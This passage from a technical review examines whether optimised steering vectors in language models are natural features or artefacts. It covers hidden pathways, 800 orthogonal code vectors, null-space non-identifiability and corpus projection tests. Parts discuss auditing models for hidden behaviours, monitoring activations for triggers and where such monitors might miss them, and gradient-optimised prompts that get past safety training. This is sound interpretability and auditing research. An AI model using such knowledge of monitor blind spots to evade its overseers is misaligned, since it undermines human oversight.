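Keeping an intervention within the network's normal workings is also difficult. The commenter had considered restricting interventions to removing directions from activations, but found that this can fail too. Suppose that an activation has size 10 along a direction $b$ that later layers ignore, and that a perpendicular direction $d$ never occurs in the network's activations. Removing the activation's component along $(b-d)/\sqrt{2}$ leaves 5 along $b$ and 5 along $d$, so the removal has introduced $d$.

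Another participant asked which texts should count as ordinary, since people write about new events and write very strange prompts. The first commenter replied that they had meant "on-manifold" to describe a network's computations, which probably reflect its training text but are distinct from it.

### Routes that open only under intervention

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, drew a similar distinction that researchers can check. They found that common interventions, including adding a difference of averages, often push activations outside their natural range. Some of these changes are harmless. For example, if no later layer uses the second number in an activation, changing it from 1 to 100 makes the activation very unusual but has no other effect. Other changes activate a "hidden pathway", a part of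 the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects behaviour under the intervention.

Their smallest example has a four-number activation vector $h$ and three units that take it as input. Unit 1 computes $0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5$, unit 2 computes $h_2 - 0.5$, and unit 3 computes $h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4$. A unit outputs zero if its result is negative. The network answers "A" if the total of the units' outputs is above zero. The contrastive vector from class B to class A is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$.

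| Activation | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Natural A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Natural B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Second B, steered: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Steering turns both B activations into "A" answers. In the first case, the answer comes entirely from unit 3, which none of the four natural activations switches on. In the second, it comes from unit 1, which also responds to a natural A. One vector can therefore use the model's own mechanism on one input and a hidden pathway on another, even if the vector is contrastive.

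Optimisation may make artefacts more likely, because a search can find combinations of directions that nobody would choose. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) shows how a direction can appear to carry information that the model stores elsewhere. Such a direction mixes a part that varies with the input but doesn't affect later layers with a part that would affect them but normally stays constant. If a researcher copies the component along this direction from one prompt's activation to another's, the variation in the first part activates the second.

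*Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case from that work in which the model had to choose the right name from two. Changing one such direction in an MLP's output cut the model's preference for the right name by 46.7%, although replacing the whole output did not reduce it at all. Such a gap is only a warning sign of an artefact, because changing the direction that the 2023 work accepted as genuine also had a larger effect than replacing the whole activation.

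To test how readily a search finds such routes, Liu and Chen (2026, *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*) planted hidden pathways in four pretrained models, from GPT-2 small to Qwen2.5-7B. Each planted unit stays at zero until the activation passes a threshold just above the highest value any test prompt produces, so the models answer all the test prompts as before. Liu and Chen could then switch the units off to see whether an intervention still worked without them.

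They used distributed alignment search, which trains a direction so that copying the component along it from one prompt to another carries over the answer. In one task, the model had to continue sentences like "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she". With three of the four kinds of planted pathway, the planted units accounted for more than half of the margin in 81 to 100% of the trained direction's successes, even though the models could already do the task. On a task about singular and plural verbs, that share was 0.2 to 7% in GPT-2 and 47 to 76% in Qwen2.5-7B for the same three kinds.

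Steering strength mattered too. Liu and Chen also trained directions on the original models, which had no planted pathways, and then applied them to the models with planted pathways at 0.2 to 4 times the normal strength. On the pronoun task, 39 to 63% of the successes in the two Pythia models still came mainly from planted units.

These results are worrying for MELBO because its score rises with any change in later activations, including the change when an inactive unit switches on. Distributed alignment search is at least optimised for a particular answer.

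The best reply is that planted pathways show only that this can happen, not how often. Liu and Chen also examined unmodified models. They reran each successful intervention while keeping later neurons within the ranges they take on natural prompts with the same answer, and measured how much of the decision disappeared. For standard interventions, at most 0.8% of successes depended heavily on activity outside those ranges. The main exception was Qwen2.5-7B, where about 30% of successes on the verb task relied on such activity when they barred the search from the direction it normally finds and from a few of the directions in which activations vary most.

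In the models with planted pathways, the check caught 80 to 94% of the cases where individual neurons left their normal range, but at most 2.6% of those where every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was abnormal.

Power Steering's directions are similar to MELBO's, which is another reason to doubt that MELBO mostly finds inactive units. If a unit outputs exactly zero below a threshold, a tiny push has no effect on it, so the unit doesn't affect the Jacobian that Power Steering uses. The argument is weaker for models whose units switch on gradually.

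Liu and Chen's check could help to show whether a particular vector is an artefact. Researchers could apply the Minecraft vector while keeping later neurons within the ranges they take when a prompt asks for Minecraft advice. If the model still talked about the game, the vector would probably be using the ordinary mechanism. Researchers could also penalise abnormal later activations during the search. On the pronoun task in GPT-2, nearly all successes came mainly from the more visible planted pathways without such a penalty, but under 5% did with it. The success rate fell only from 94–98% to 87–89%. The penalty helped little when the search could not use the genuine directions, because the remaining successes still came almost entirely from planted units.

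### A search that can produce almost anything

Turner pointed out that optimisation can make even a network with random weights state a chosen fact. This is also one of the best arguments for suspecting that the behaviours are artefacts, because a successful search proves little unless we know what else it could have produced. Turner wanted someone to measure how far MELBO brings out behaviours that already exist in the model.

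The same problem affects other methods. Grant and colleagues discuss theoretical work suggesting that, under certain assumptions, a powerful enough non-linear mapping can match any network to any algorithm. Liu and Chen saw something similar on a small scale in GPT-2. When they barred the search from the genuine directions, it still succeeded on 12 to 26% of the pronoun examples with the more visible pathways, and each success came mainly from planted units. One commenter noted that a search over tokens is flexible too, so the objection also applies to the proposal to validate a vector by searching for a matching prompt.

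The objection is weaker against MELBO, whose objective does not specify a behaviour. Adjusting the settings by hand makes little difference, because picking one vector from all the results of 1,000 settings would add only about 17 bits of information, far too little to supply the rules of Minecraft.

The artefact objection has more force against supervised vectors. To measure how much, researchers could compare two models that are identical except that one has been trained for a certain behaviour. They could train a vector towards the behaviour in each model, then compare how long the vector has to be and how well it works on new prompts. If both vectors had to be equally long and worked equally well on new prompts, they would be creating the behaviour. If a short vector worked on many prompts in the trained model, while the other model needed a long vector that worked only on the prompt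 used to train it, the trained model probably had the behaviour already.

### Steering vectors as adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are photographs, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can make an image classifier label a dog as a toaster. To find such a change, the attacker usually sets a maximum size and uses gradients to move the output as far as possible within that limit. MELBO solves nearly the same problem, with source-layer activations in place of the pixels, target-layer activations in place of the label, and $R$ as the size limit.

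A commenter on Mack and Turner's post described MELBO as the attack step of latent adversarial training without the training step. In latent adversarial training, developers search for small changes to a model's activations that make it misbehave, then train it to behave well despite them. Mack agreed that this was roughly right.

If MELBO is an attack, its vectors might exploit sensitivities of the model that have nothing to do with meaning, as the noise added to the dog photograph seems to. But the Minecraft vector affected answers to several unrelated questions, and the arithmetic vectors worked on new numbers. Vectors that exploited a sensitivity specific to one prompt would be unlikely to do that.

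On a middle view, an unnatural input can set off a real mechanism, much as a wire that bypasses a light switch can still light the bulb. *Between the Bars* supports this view for prompts optimised by gradient to get past a model's safety training. It found that these prompts were far from ordinary text, yet changed the model's activations in a structured, understandable way. For steering vectors, this would mean that the vector triggers a natural behaviour in an unnatural way. The Minecraft answers fit this reading, since the model adopted the right game but got the wolf's food wrong.

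The commenter also suggested running MELBO on a language model that has been through latent adversarial training. When developers train image models to resist attacks, the attacks that still work look much more meaningful to people, and MELBO might likewise find more meaningful behaviours in such a language model. The training should weaken the model's response to arbitrary pushes while preserving the responses it needs for its normal work. If vectors for German or Minecraft still turned up, they would probably reflect more than a general weakness to attack. If the search produced only rephrasings, the sceptics would have a good case. The training would have to target unrelated behaviours, since it could otherwise suppress those being tested.

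### Why an off-manifold vector may still be useful

An off-manifold vector can be useful to an auditor, because a method limited to the states that ordinary text produces would miss a behaviour that ordinary text never triggers. Mack uses this argument against relying only on sparse autoencoders, a standard tool for listing a model's features. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a few directions at a time, chosen from a long list. In the 2024 post on *deep causal transcoding*, Mack points out that if a feature is never active in the training text, nothing in training pushes the autoencoder to include it, because it would not help to rebuild anything. Mack also gives a counterargument, that a model may track whether its input is unusual even on ordinary text, and an autoencoder could learn the features that do so. Mack considers this plausible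 but far from certain.

An autoencoder may miss even a feature that ordinary text activates. In *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?*, Dunefsky cites findings that autoencoders trained on the same data from different random starting points learn different features, and often miss some. Dunefsky sees this as a serious limitation for finding the worst behaviours, and values MELBO partly for that reason.

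Mack also sees a practical advantage in having a vector rather than a strange prompt that triggers a behaviour. An auditor with only one odd prompt cannot tell whether the response is a fluke. A vector lets the auditor steer the model on many inputs and see whether, for example, it keeps inserting subtle errors into code. Mack further suggests training many vectors before a model's release, then monitoring whether its activations in use resemble any of them. Monitoring depends more on the vectors being natural, because it could miss a real trigger that produces a different internal state from the vector, as the password in Mack's mathematics experiment may have done.

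How much the dispute matters depends on what the vector is used for. It is central if the vector is meant to explain how a model works. Anyone who claims that the Minecraft vector is how the model represents Minecraft must show that the model uses that direction when it processes text about the game. Liu and Chen, following Grant and colleagues, judge an intervention by the claim it is meant to support. Abnormal activity in later layers undermines a claim about the model's natural mechanism, but may be acceptable if the claim is only that a direction is sufficient to control the behaviour.

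For auditing, the most important question is whether anything in real use can trigger the behaviour. Mack and Turner's planted phrases never appeared in response to ordinary text, but a prompt with the right digits produced them reliably. If no prompt can trigger a behaviour, a vector that produces it is a false alarm for a model that people can use only through text. It is more serious for a model with public weights, because anyone who runs the model can add the vector. Even false alarms may be worth the time if the alternative is to miss something. Mack adds that if the search found nothing beyond what other interpretability methods had found, that would be some reassurance about their coverage.

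To control a model, a vector only has to work reliably without doing too much damage. A developer who wants answers in German doesn't need to care whether the vector matches the model's own representation of German, but would care if the German came out ungrammatical, as it did in the ARENA replication. An off-manifold vector can also fail in ways that testing misses. Grant and colleagues describe dormant changes, in which an intervention looks harmless in the contexts researchers tested but alters the answer in another. Because nobody can test every context, they recommend reporting how far an intervention departs from natural activations and testing it across varied contexts.

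## Whether a natural feature must be a single direction

Arguments for and against naturalness both tend to assume that a behaviour has one direction, which an optimised vector either finds or misses. This assumption is hard to maintain given the result in *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Jacob G-W, 2024), which reported more than 800 steering vectors, all perpendicular to one another, that each made a small chat model write code. If one of them is the model's own direction for code, the others need another explanation.

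### The search that found them

Jacob G-W searched for further vectors in Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat, whose activations have 2,048 dimensions. The search started from a MELBO vector $\theta_0$ of norm 7 that made the model reply in Python when added at layer 8.

1. Add $\theta_0$ at layer 8 while the model processes one prompt, and record the activations at layer 16, averaged over the tokens.
2. Take a new vector $\theta$, add it at layer 8 instead, and use gradient descent to bring the averaged layer-16 activations close to the recorded ones.
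3. After every step of the descent, remove from $\theta$ whatever part of it lies along $\theta_0$ or along any vector already found.
4. Add the finished vector to the list and start again.

The removal in step 3 is the ordinary projection

$$\theta \;\leftarrow\; \theta - \sum_j \langle \theta, \hat\theta_j\rangle\, \hat\theta_j,$$

where $\hat\theta_j$ is the $j$-th earlier vector rescaled to length 1. With two numbers, if $\theta_0 = (0, 3)$ and the descent has reached $\theta = (2, 1)$, the projection leaves $(2, 0)$. Unlike MELBO, this search put no limit on the length of the new vectors.

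A space of 2,048 dimensions can hold at most 2,048 mutually perpendicular vectors. The search found 1,558 before the remaining ones shrank to zero. Up to the 800s, nearly all of them made the model write code, mostly in Python and sometimes in other languages such as JavaScript. After that the effect became inconsistent, and from about the 1,032nd vector most outputs contained no code. The code-writing effect also carried over to other kinds of prompt. The code was often poor. For example, the first new vector produced a function header with a missing bracket, and the JavaScript from the 893rd would not have run.

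The new vectors were much longer than the original, with norms of about 20. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model gave its ordinary reply.

Averages of the vectors also made the model write code once Jacob G-W multiplied them by $\sqrt n$ to restore their length. Before this correction, the average of the first 20 produced no code, and the average of the first two produced it only sometimes. A commenter had pointed out that these averages were short. By Pythagoras, the sum of $n$ perpendicular vectors of length $a$ has length $a\sqrt n$, so their average has length $a/\sqrt n$. For 20 vectors of length 20 that is about 4.5, below the length at which the individual vectors had stopped working. The same correction mostly worked for vectors that made the model write as an alien species, but only sometimes for vectors that made it set science problems.

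### Redundant storage or adversarial vectors

Jacob G-W offered two explanations but was not convinced by either. The first is that the model stores common features redundantly. Language models appear to represent many more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere. Code occurs alongside many other topics, and several directions for code would let the model use whichever interferes least with the other features in the text.

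If redundant storage explains why a feature has many directions, common features should have more of them than rare ones. The data seemed to fit at first, because Jacob G-W found that next-token probabilities stayed close to those of the original vector for far more of the code vectors than of the alien or science vectors. After reading more of the outputs, Jacob G-W decided that this measure had been misleading and that the alien and science behaviours also had about 800 vectors each. Redundant storage also seems an unlikely reason for a model to need 800 directions for one feature, as Jacob G-W acknowledged.

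The second explanation is that the new vectors are adversarial and work by pushing the model off-manifold. Their length supports this, but the search did not penalise length, so shorter vectors might exist. The vectors also worked on prompts that were not used to train them, which is evidence against this explanation. Jacob G-W further argued that a search for adversarial vectors should not find different numbers of them for different concepts. The revised count removes that argument too, because it is roughly 800 vectors for each of three unrelated behaviours. This suggests that the number depends more on the layers between 8 and 16 than on what the vectors make the model write.

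Checking whether any of the vectors is strongly present when the unsteered model writes code could separate the explanations. Jacob G-W proposed this check but did not carry it out.

Commenters suggested a simpler possibility, in which there is one true code direction $d$ and each of the 800 vectors contains some of it, mixed with a large remainder that has little effect. In the running example where later layers multiply the first number by 10 and the second by 0.1, the perpendicular vectors $(1, 1)$ and $(1, -1)$ become $(10, 0.1)$ and $(10, -0.1)$, which are almost parallel. One commenter checked this on the real model with an unrelated question about feeding a cat, and found that the layer-16 activations under different code vectors were very similar, while those under random vectors were not.

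Geometry limits how much a single direction can explain, though. If a set of vectors are mutually perpendicular, the squares of their cosine similarities with any fixed direction add up to at most 1. With 800 such vectors, the typical similarity with $d$ can be at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A random vector in 2,048 dimensions typically has an absolute similarity of about 0.022. The code vectors would therefore contain at most about 1.6 times as much of $d$ as random vectors of the same length, which is a small difference for an effect that random vectors seem not to have.

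### The null-space argument

The idea that a steering vector has one part that affects the model's behaviour and another that doesn't can also be stated exactly. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (Venkatesh and Kurapath, 2026) uses the exact version to argue that behaviour alone can never single out one vector.

Let $o$ be the model's logits, the raw scores it gives every token in the vocabulary before turning them into probabilities. For a small push, the steered logits are approximately

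$$o \approx o_0 + \alpha J v,$$

where $o_0$ is the unsteered value and $J$ is the Jacobian from the steered layer to the logits. If the vocabulary has $V$ tokens and an activation holds $d$ numbers, $J$ has $V$ rows and $d$ columns. Its null space is the set of vectors $v_0$ with $Jv_0 = 0$, meaning pushes that change no logit at all. Suppose that the null space contains some $v_0$ other than zero. Then for every number $\beta$,

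$$J(v + \beta v_0) = Jv + \beta J v_0 = Jv.$$

Every vector $v + \beta v_0$ has the same effect as $v$. Unless $v$ is a multiple of $v_0$, these vectors all point in different directions, so infinitely many directions have this same effect. The null space has $d - \mathrm{rank}(J)$ dimensions, where the rank is the number of independent directions in which $J$ can move the logits, so the argument works whenever the rank is below $d$.

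Take a model with activations of three numbers and a vocabulary of two tokens, and let

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 & 2 \\ 0 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_0 = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 1 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Here $Jv = (2, 0)$ and $Jv_0 = (0, 0)$. Subtracting $v_0$ from $v$ gives $v' = (0, -1, 1)$, and $Jv'$ is also $(2, 0)$. The vectors $v$ and $v'$ have exactly the same effect on the output even though they are perpendicular. The second vector, $v'$, is longer, as Jacob G-W's later vectors were.

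The average of $v$ and $v'$ is $(0.5, -0.5, 0.5)$, which $J$ also sends to $(2, 0)$. In a linear model, averaging vectors with the same effect keeps that effect at full strength without rescaling, because the vectors share the part that produces the effect and averaging shrinks only the parts the model ignores. However, the plain averages of the code vectors failed, and they worked only when rescaled to about the original length. A shared direction plus ignored remainders therefore cannot fully explain the code vectors, and the response between layers 8 and 16 must be strongly nonlinear at these lengths.

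One nonlinear explanation that fits is that the model writes code whenever the steering vector's component in some large subspace is long enough, whatever its direction there. This would explain why single vectors fail when shortened to norm 7 and why averaged vectors fail until their length is restored. But if the subspace had 800 dimensions, about 60% of a random vector's length would lie inside it, so random vectors of norm 32 or so should also make the model write code. Steering with a few of them would test the idea.

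### Whether real models have such a null space

Venkatesh and Kurapath's toy example, like the one above, has fewer tokens than activation numbers, so some direction must leave every logit unchanged. But real language models have vocabularies of 50,000 tokens or more and activations of a few thousand numbers. A matrix with 50,000 rows and 4,096 columns can have rank 4,096, in which case only the zero vector leaves every logit unchanged. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge that the maximum rank is $d$, and rely on an effective rank that ignores directions with a small enough effect.

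The weak direction still has a small effect, however. In the running example, a push of length 100 along it moves the output as far as a push of length 1 along the sensitive direction. So many vectors have similar effects as long as their weak components are not too long, but it is no longer exactly true that infinitely many have identical effects.

The ranks in the paper do not show how weak those components are. Venkatesh and Kurapath recorded activations on 200 prompts and found that they varied appreciably in 57 to 63 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and in 116 to 139 of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. If each prompt supplied one activation, the count could not have exceeded 200 for any model. More importantly, the count measures how activations vary on ordinary text, whereas the theorem concerns what later layers respond to. These can differ in the cases that worry sceptics,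 as with the "mode" variable in the checkout program. Venkatesh and Kurapath say they did not verify that the two kinds of null space coincide.

The argument also works only if the same direction is invisible on every prompt, because $J$ depends on the activations and so can differ between prompts. Suppose the output depends on the first and second of three numbers on one prompt, and on the first and third on another. Each prompt has an invisible direction, but no direction is invisible on both, so testing the second prompt would distinguish vectors that had the same effect on the first. Venkatesh and Kurapath reply that more prompts do not help if they all respond to the same subspace, which is true but assumes that the prompts do share a subspace.

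### The experiments on five traits

They tested whether an altered vector steers as well as the original. For each of five traits, they computed a contrastive vector $v$ at the middle layer of each model, using 50 pairs of prompts. They added to $v$ a random perpendicular vector of length 1 and compared the texts steered by the original and altered vectors on 100 new prompts. Automatic classifiers scored how strongly each text showed the trait.

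The comparison uses Cohen's $d$, the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of the scores. Venkatesh and Kurapath treat a $d$ below 0.2 in size as negligible. The table gives the mean size of $d$ in two of their tests, one with 10 random vectors and one with 50.

| Trait | Llama, 10 vectors | Qwen, 10 vectors | Llama, 50 vectors | Qwen, 50 vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
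| Formality | 0.059 | 0.151 | 0.124 | 0.119 |
| Politeness | 0.159 | 0.120 | 0.243 | 0.095 |
| Sentiment | 0.104 | 0.150 | 0.265 | 0.291 |
| Truthfulness | 0.085 | 0.092 | 0.108 | 0.185 |
| Agreeableness | 0.186 | 0.156 | 0.080 | 0.121 |

Most of these are small, though three of the ten values in the larger test exceed the threshold. In a further test on prompts with different topics and genres, $d$ reached about 0.7 for truthfulness and agreeableness on the familiar prompts. Venkatesh and Kurapath attribute this to noisy classifiers.

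The random vectors had length 1, while $v$ kept whatever length the averaging gave it. If $v$ was much longer than 1, adding a random vector hardly changed it, and we could learn little from the small differences. An appendix reports a stricter test, which used a random vector as long as $v$ and compared the logits directly. Adding this vector clearly changed the output, moving the logits 54 to 84% as far as $v$ had in Llama and 85 to 105% as far in Qwen.

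Venkatesh and Kurapath read the same data as support, because replacing $v$ with a random vector moved the logits further than adding a random vector to $v$ did. Simple geometry predicts this result without any null space. If $v$ moves the logits by $a$ and an unrelated vector moves them by $b$, adding the unrelated vector to $v$ changes them by $b$, while replacing $v$ with it changes them by about $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$, which is always larger. This formula matches the measured distances to within 15% for all ten combinations of trait and model.

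The paper also lacks an effect size for steered text against unsteered text. Without one, a small difference between $v$ and its altered version could mean that both steer equally well or that neither does much. This matters most where the paper compares contrastive vectors with the first principal component, the direction in which the activations from the same prompts vary most. For sentiment in Llama, the two vectors pointed in largely opposite directions (cosine similarity −0.54), but the sentiment scores differed by only $d = 0.19$. Venkatesh and Kurapath take this as striking evidence that different directions are equivalent, but a simpler reading is that neither vector changed the sentiment much, especially since the sign of a principal component is arbitrary and nothing in the method makes it point towards positive sentiment.

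The experiments do support a weaker claim than indistinguishability, namely that a trait score changes little even when the output changes a lot in unrelated ways. A random push alters thousands of logits in no consistent direction, and the text stays about as formal as before. A formality score therefore cannot distinguish a clean formality vector from one with a good deal of unrelated material mixed in.

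### Different training runs and different recipes

Jacob G-W forced each vector away from the others, but optimisation can also reach different directions without that constraint. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) trained steering vectors for Gemma 3 12B on a task in which the model sees inputs and outputs of a numerical function, identified only by a random codename, and must later describe the function in words. They added the vector only at the codename's tokens, so it had to make the codename stand for the right function.

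The obvious contrastive vector for this task is the average activation on the concept's real name minus the activation on the codename. It worked well in early layers. The trained vectors also worked, but they had very low cosine similarity with the contrastive vectors, and were no closer to the one for their own function than to those for other functions. Five training runs for the same function, differing only in random seed, gave vectors with low similarity to one another.

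Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned one layer of the model with a LoRA adapter, a small trainable addition to the weights that could in principle have added a different vector at every token. They compared the vectors it added at 20 tokens from a training example and 20 from a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar, and nearly all of them lay along one line. Within a single run, training thus settled on one direction and applied it almost everywhere, though for the trained steering vectors, the direction depended on the seed.

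Two vectors with low cosine similarity can still share a useful part. If two vectors of equal length each consist of the same useful part plus an unrelated remainder, a cosine similarity of 0.1 means that the useful part makes up almost a third of each vector's length. Another of Wang and colleagues' tasks, in which the model learned to prefer safe options to risky ones, gives a hint of such a part. They looked up the tokens whose output directions lay closest to each vector. For a vector extracted from the fine-tuned adapter, these included words for lowering, reduction and caution in several languages. The lists for directly trained vectors were less readable, but many of their tokens still fitted the task. Averaging vectors from many seeds would be a natural next test, since a shared part would survive and unrelated remainders would mostly cancel.

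Comparisons between recipes show a similar split between direction and effect. Nguyen, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, gave models multiple-choice questions containing a hint towards a wrong answer, such as an opinion credited to a Stanford professor. They steered the models to mention the hint in their written reasoning, using four kinds of vector:

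- a contrastive vector from the model's own answers,
- a contrastive vector from template texts,
- an optimised vector trained on text that mentions the particular hint,
- an optimised vector trained on one fixed sentence about considering the hints in the problem.

With Gemma-3 12B on MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, all four vectors raised the share of answers that mentioned the hint by 24 to 28 percentage points. The two contrastive vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.80, but the optimised vectors were roughly perpendicular to them. The comparison is weakened because these similarities come from GPQA, a set of harder science questions on which steering had a much smaller effect. On two smaller models, the vectors had little effect on average.

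In the same experiments, Nguyen and colleagues trained contrastive vectors on one kind of hint or question set and applied them to another. The size of the effect closely followed how steerable the new setting was (a correlation of 0.87 across hints and 0.97 across question sets) and barely depended on how well the vector had worked where it was trained. Noise shared between the measurements accounts for part of those correlations, but the conclusion held after controlling for it. The model seems closer to mentioning a hint in some settings than in others, and many different vectors can get it to do so.

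*Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) found much the same among contrastive vectors alone. Vectors built from differently formatted prompts had similar average effects, and with every format 29 to 43% of test cases moved in the wrong direction. A later study, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), identified one source of this unevenness. A contrastive vector is an average of individual differences, and it steers strongly, with few cases going wrong, when those differences point the same way. When they scatter, the average represents none of them very well. Researchers can therefore measure how far a trait has a single direction, and the answer varies from trait to trait.

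Even a successful contrastive vector may combine several concepts. *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method that splits one vector into several component vectors with separate meanings. For a set of medical questions, these included signalling pathways, disease, treatment and the way research papers frame their findings. With another random seed, the same families of concept came back, but the number of vectors and how finely they divided the concepts changed. In the puzzle model of Nwadike and colleagues, two notions of "correct" had different directions. The cosine similarities between the direction for "a solution is still reachable" and the direction for "the final answer will be right" were only around 0.5 even in the attention heads, where they were highest.

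### What many directions mean for naturalness

A behaviour can be natural even if most of the vectors that produce it are not. Many inputs to a network can lead to the same later state, so 800 different vectors that make a model write code could all trigger one ordinary code-writing mechanism. But hidden pathways like those that Liu and Chen planted also add ways to reach an output, so the number of working vectors is poor evidence of whether the behaviour is natural.

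Making the model write code is not enough to show that a vector is the model's representation of code. The same evidence would support hundreds of perpendicular vectors equally well, and they cannot all be the single direction for code. Picking one requires a criterion besides behaviour, and length is an obvious candidate. In the linear picture, exactly one vector with a given effect is the shortest, because any component in the null space adds length without changing the effect. For the matrix above, it is $(2/3, -1/3, 1/3)$, with length 0.82. This gives some support to Mack and Turner's preference for a small $R$ and a long search, which should leave less room for components that have no effect.

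The shortest vector may still not be the one the model uses. Earlier layers might write $(1, 0, 0)$, and later layers would respond in the same way because the difference does not affect them. Under the first meaning of "natural", later layers must read the direction and earlier layers must write it, and here these are separate conditions. Every vector in the family contains what the later layers read, but no steering experiment can show which of them the earlier layers write, because that is a fact about the unsteered model.

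A natural feature also need not be a single direction. If the model represents code by a subspace with many dimensions, or by slightly different directions in different contexts, then two vectors could both belong to the feature without matching. A cosine similarity near zero between two vectors trained for the same behaviour therefore doesn't show that either is an artefact.

An auditor who searches under Mack and Turner's orthogonality constraint could therefore find hundreds of versions of the same behaviour. Comparing the vectors' effects at the target layer, as deep causal transcoding does, guards against this better. Mack's proposed monitoring has the same problem at the source layer, because a trigger could produce the behaviour along a direction perpendicular to the stored one. The code vectors' effects had become very similar by layer 16, so a monitor there would have a better chance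 of detecting the behaviour.

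## Whether the direction appears on ordinary text

Steering cannot show whether a model ever uses a direction on its own, but recording the model's activations on ordinary text can. A researcher runs the unmodified model over a large body of text, records the activation $h$ for each token at the layer where the vector $v$ enters, and computes

$$s(h) = \frac{\langle h - \mu,\ v\rangle}{\|v\|},$$

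where $\mu$ is the average activation over the whole text. This score, the projection, measures how far the activation extends along the vector. Subtracting $\mu$ removes whatever all activations share, which could otherwise give every passage a high score. The researcher then sorts the tokens by score and reads the passages around the highest ones.

In the two-number example, the German vector is $(0, 3)$ and the four texts average $(2, 3.5)$. The German texts score 0.5 and 2.5, and the English texts score −2.5 and −0.5. Steering with $\alpha = 1$ adds 3 to any score, so it raises the higher English text to 2.5, the same score as the higher German text. Steering with $\alpha = 4$ raises that English text to 11.5, far above the original scores of all four texts.

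### Reading the top passages

The most favourable result is a clear theme in the top passages that matches the steered behaviour. If those for the Minecraft vector were game guides, the unmodified model's activations would already move along that direction when it processes text about the game. The passages would also be candidate prompts, and a researcher could test one by putting it before an ordinary question and checking whether the unsteered model answers as the steered one does.

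If the passages have no common theme, the model may not use the direction on ordinary text, or the corpus may contain too little of the relevant text. Most of the vector may also be unrelated to its effect, as may be true of the 800 perpendicular code vectors. Its scores would then mainly reflect those unrelated components.

If even the highest scores are very low, ordinary text never moves the activations as far along the direction as steering does. Judging whether a score is low requires a baseline, because even a random direction has a highest-scoring passage. If the scores follow a bell curve, the highest of a million will be nearly 5 standard deviations above the average by chance. If a vector's best passage reaches only that level and steering moves the activation by 30 standard deviations, no passage in the text comes close to the steered state.

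Top passages can also make a direction look more meaningful than it is. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) ranked a million tokens of web text in this way, but they used units of a network they had trained on activations rather than steering vectors. The top three passages for a baseball unit were all about baseball. Those for a unit linked to contradiction all contained a contrast, such as a writer who loves yellow except as pollen on the driveway. Both lists look convincing, but in tests on labelled examples the baseball unit scored a matching example above a non-matching one 99% of the time, while the contradiction unit did so only 74% of the time (guessing would give 50%). Reading passages from the middle of the ranking as well would help to reveal such a difference.

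The mixed directions that *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* warned about can also score highly on ordinary text for the wrong reason. Suppose the part that varies without any effect is high on legal documents, while the normally constant part makes the model write code. The vector then produces code, but its top passages are legal documents, and the researcher could notice this mismatch. If the part without any effect were instead high on programming tutorials, there would be no mismatch, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model uses the whole vector to represent code.

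A sharper test is whether the vector separates labelled texts. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* projected activations from texts that did and did not show a trait onto the trait's contrastive vector, for 36 traits in Llama 2-7B-Chat. Steering was more reliable for traits where the projections of the two groups were further apart relative to their spread. A contrastive vector separates the averages of its own training texts by construction, but optimisation does not guarantee any such separation. If the Minecraft vector separated passages about the game from passages about other games, that would therefore be fairly strong evidence that the model uses the direction on real text.

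### Measuring how unusual a steered activation is

The simplest measure compares the length of the added vector with the length of a typical activation. Luo and colleagues set the steering strength to a multiple $r$ of the average activation length and observed that steering vectors often need $r$ close to 1 or higher. At $r = 1$, adding a vector perpendicular to an activation of average length turns the activation by 45 degrees and makes it about 41% longer.

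Length alone ignores the fact that activations vary far more in some directions than in others. The Mahalanobis distance takes this into account:

$$D(h) = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top\, \Sigma^{-1}\, (h-\mu)}.$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number in the activation varies and how the numbers vary together. Multiplying by its inverse shrinks differences in directions where activations vary a lot and magnifies them where activations vary little.

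Suppose that activations hold two numbers with average 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the two usually rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ 0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma^{-1} = \frac{1}{0.19}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -0.9 \\ -0.9 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

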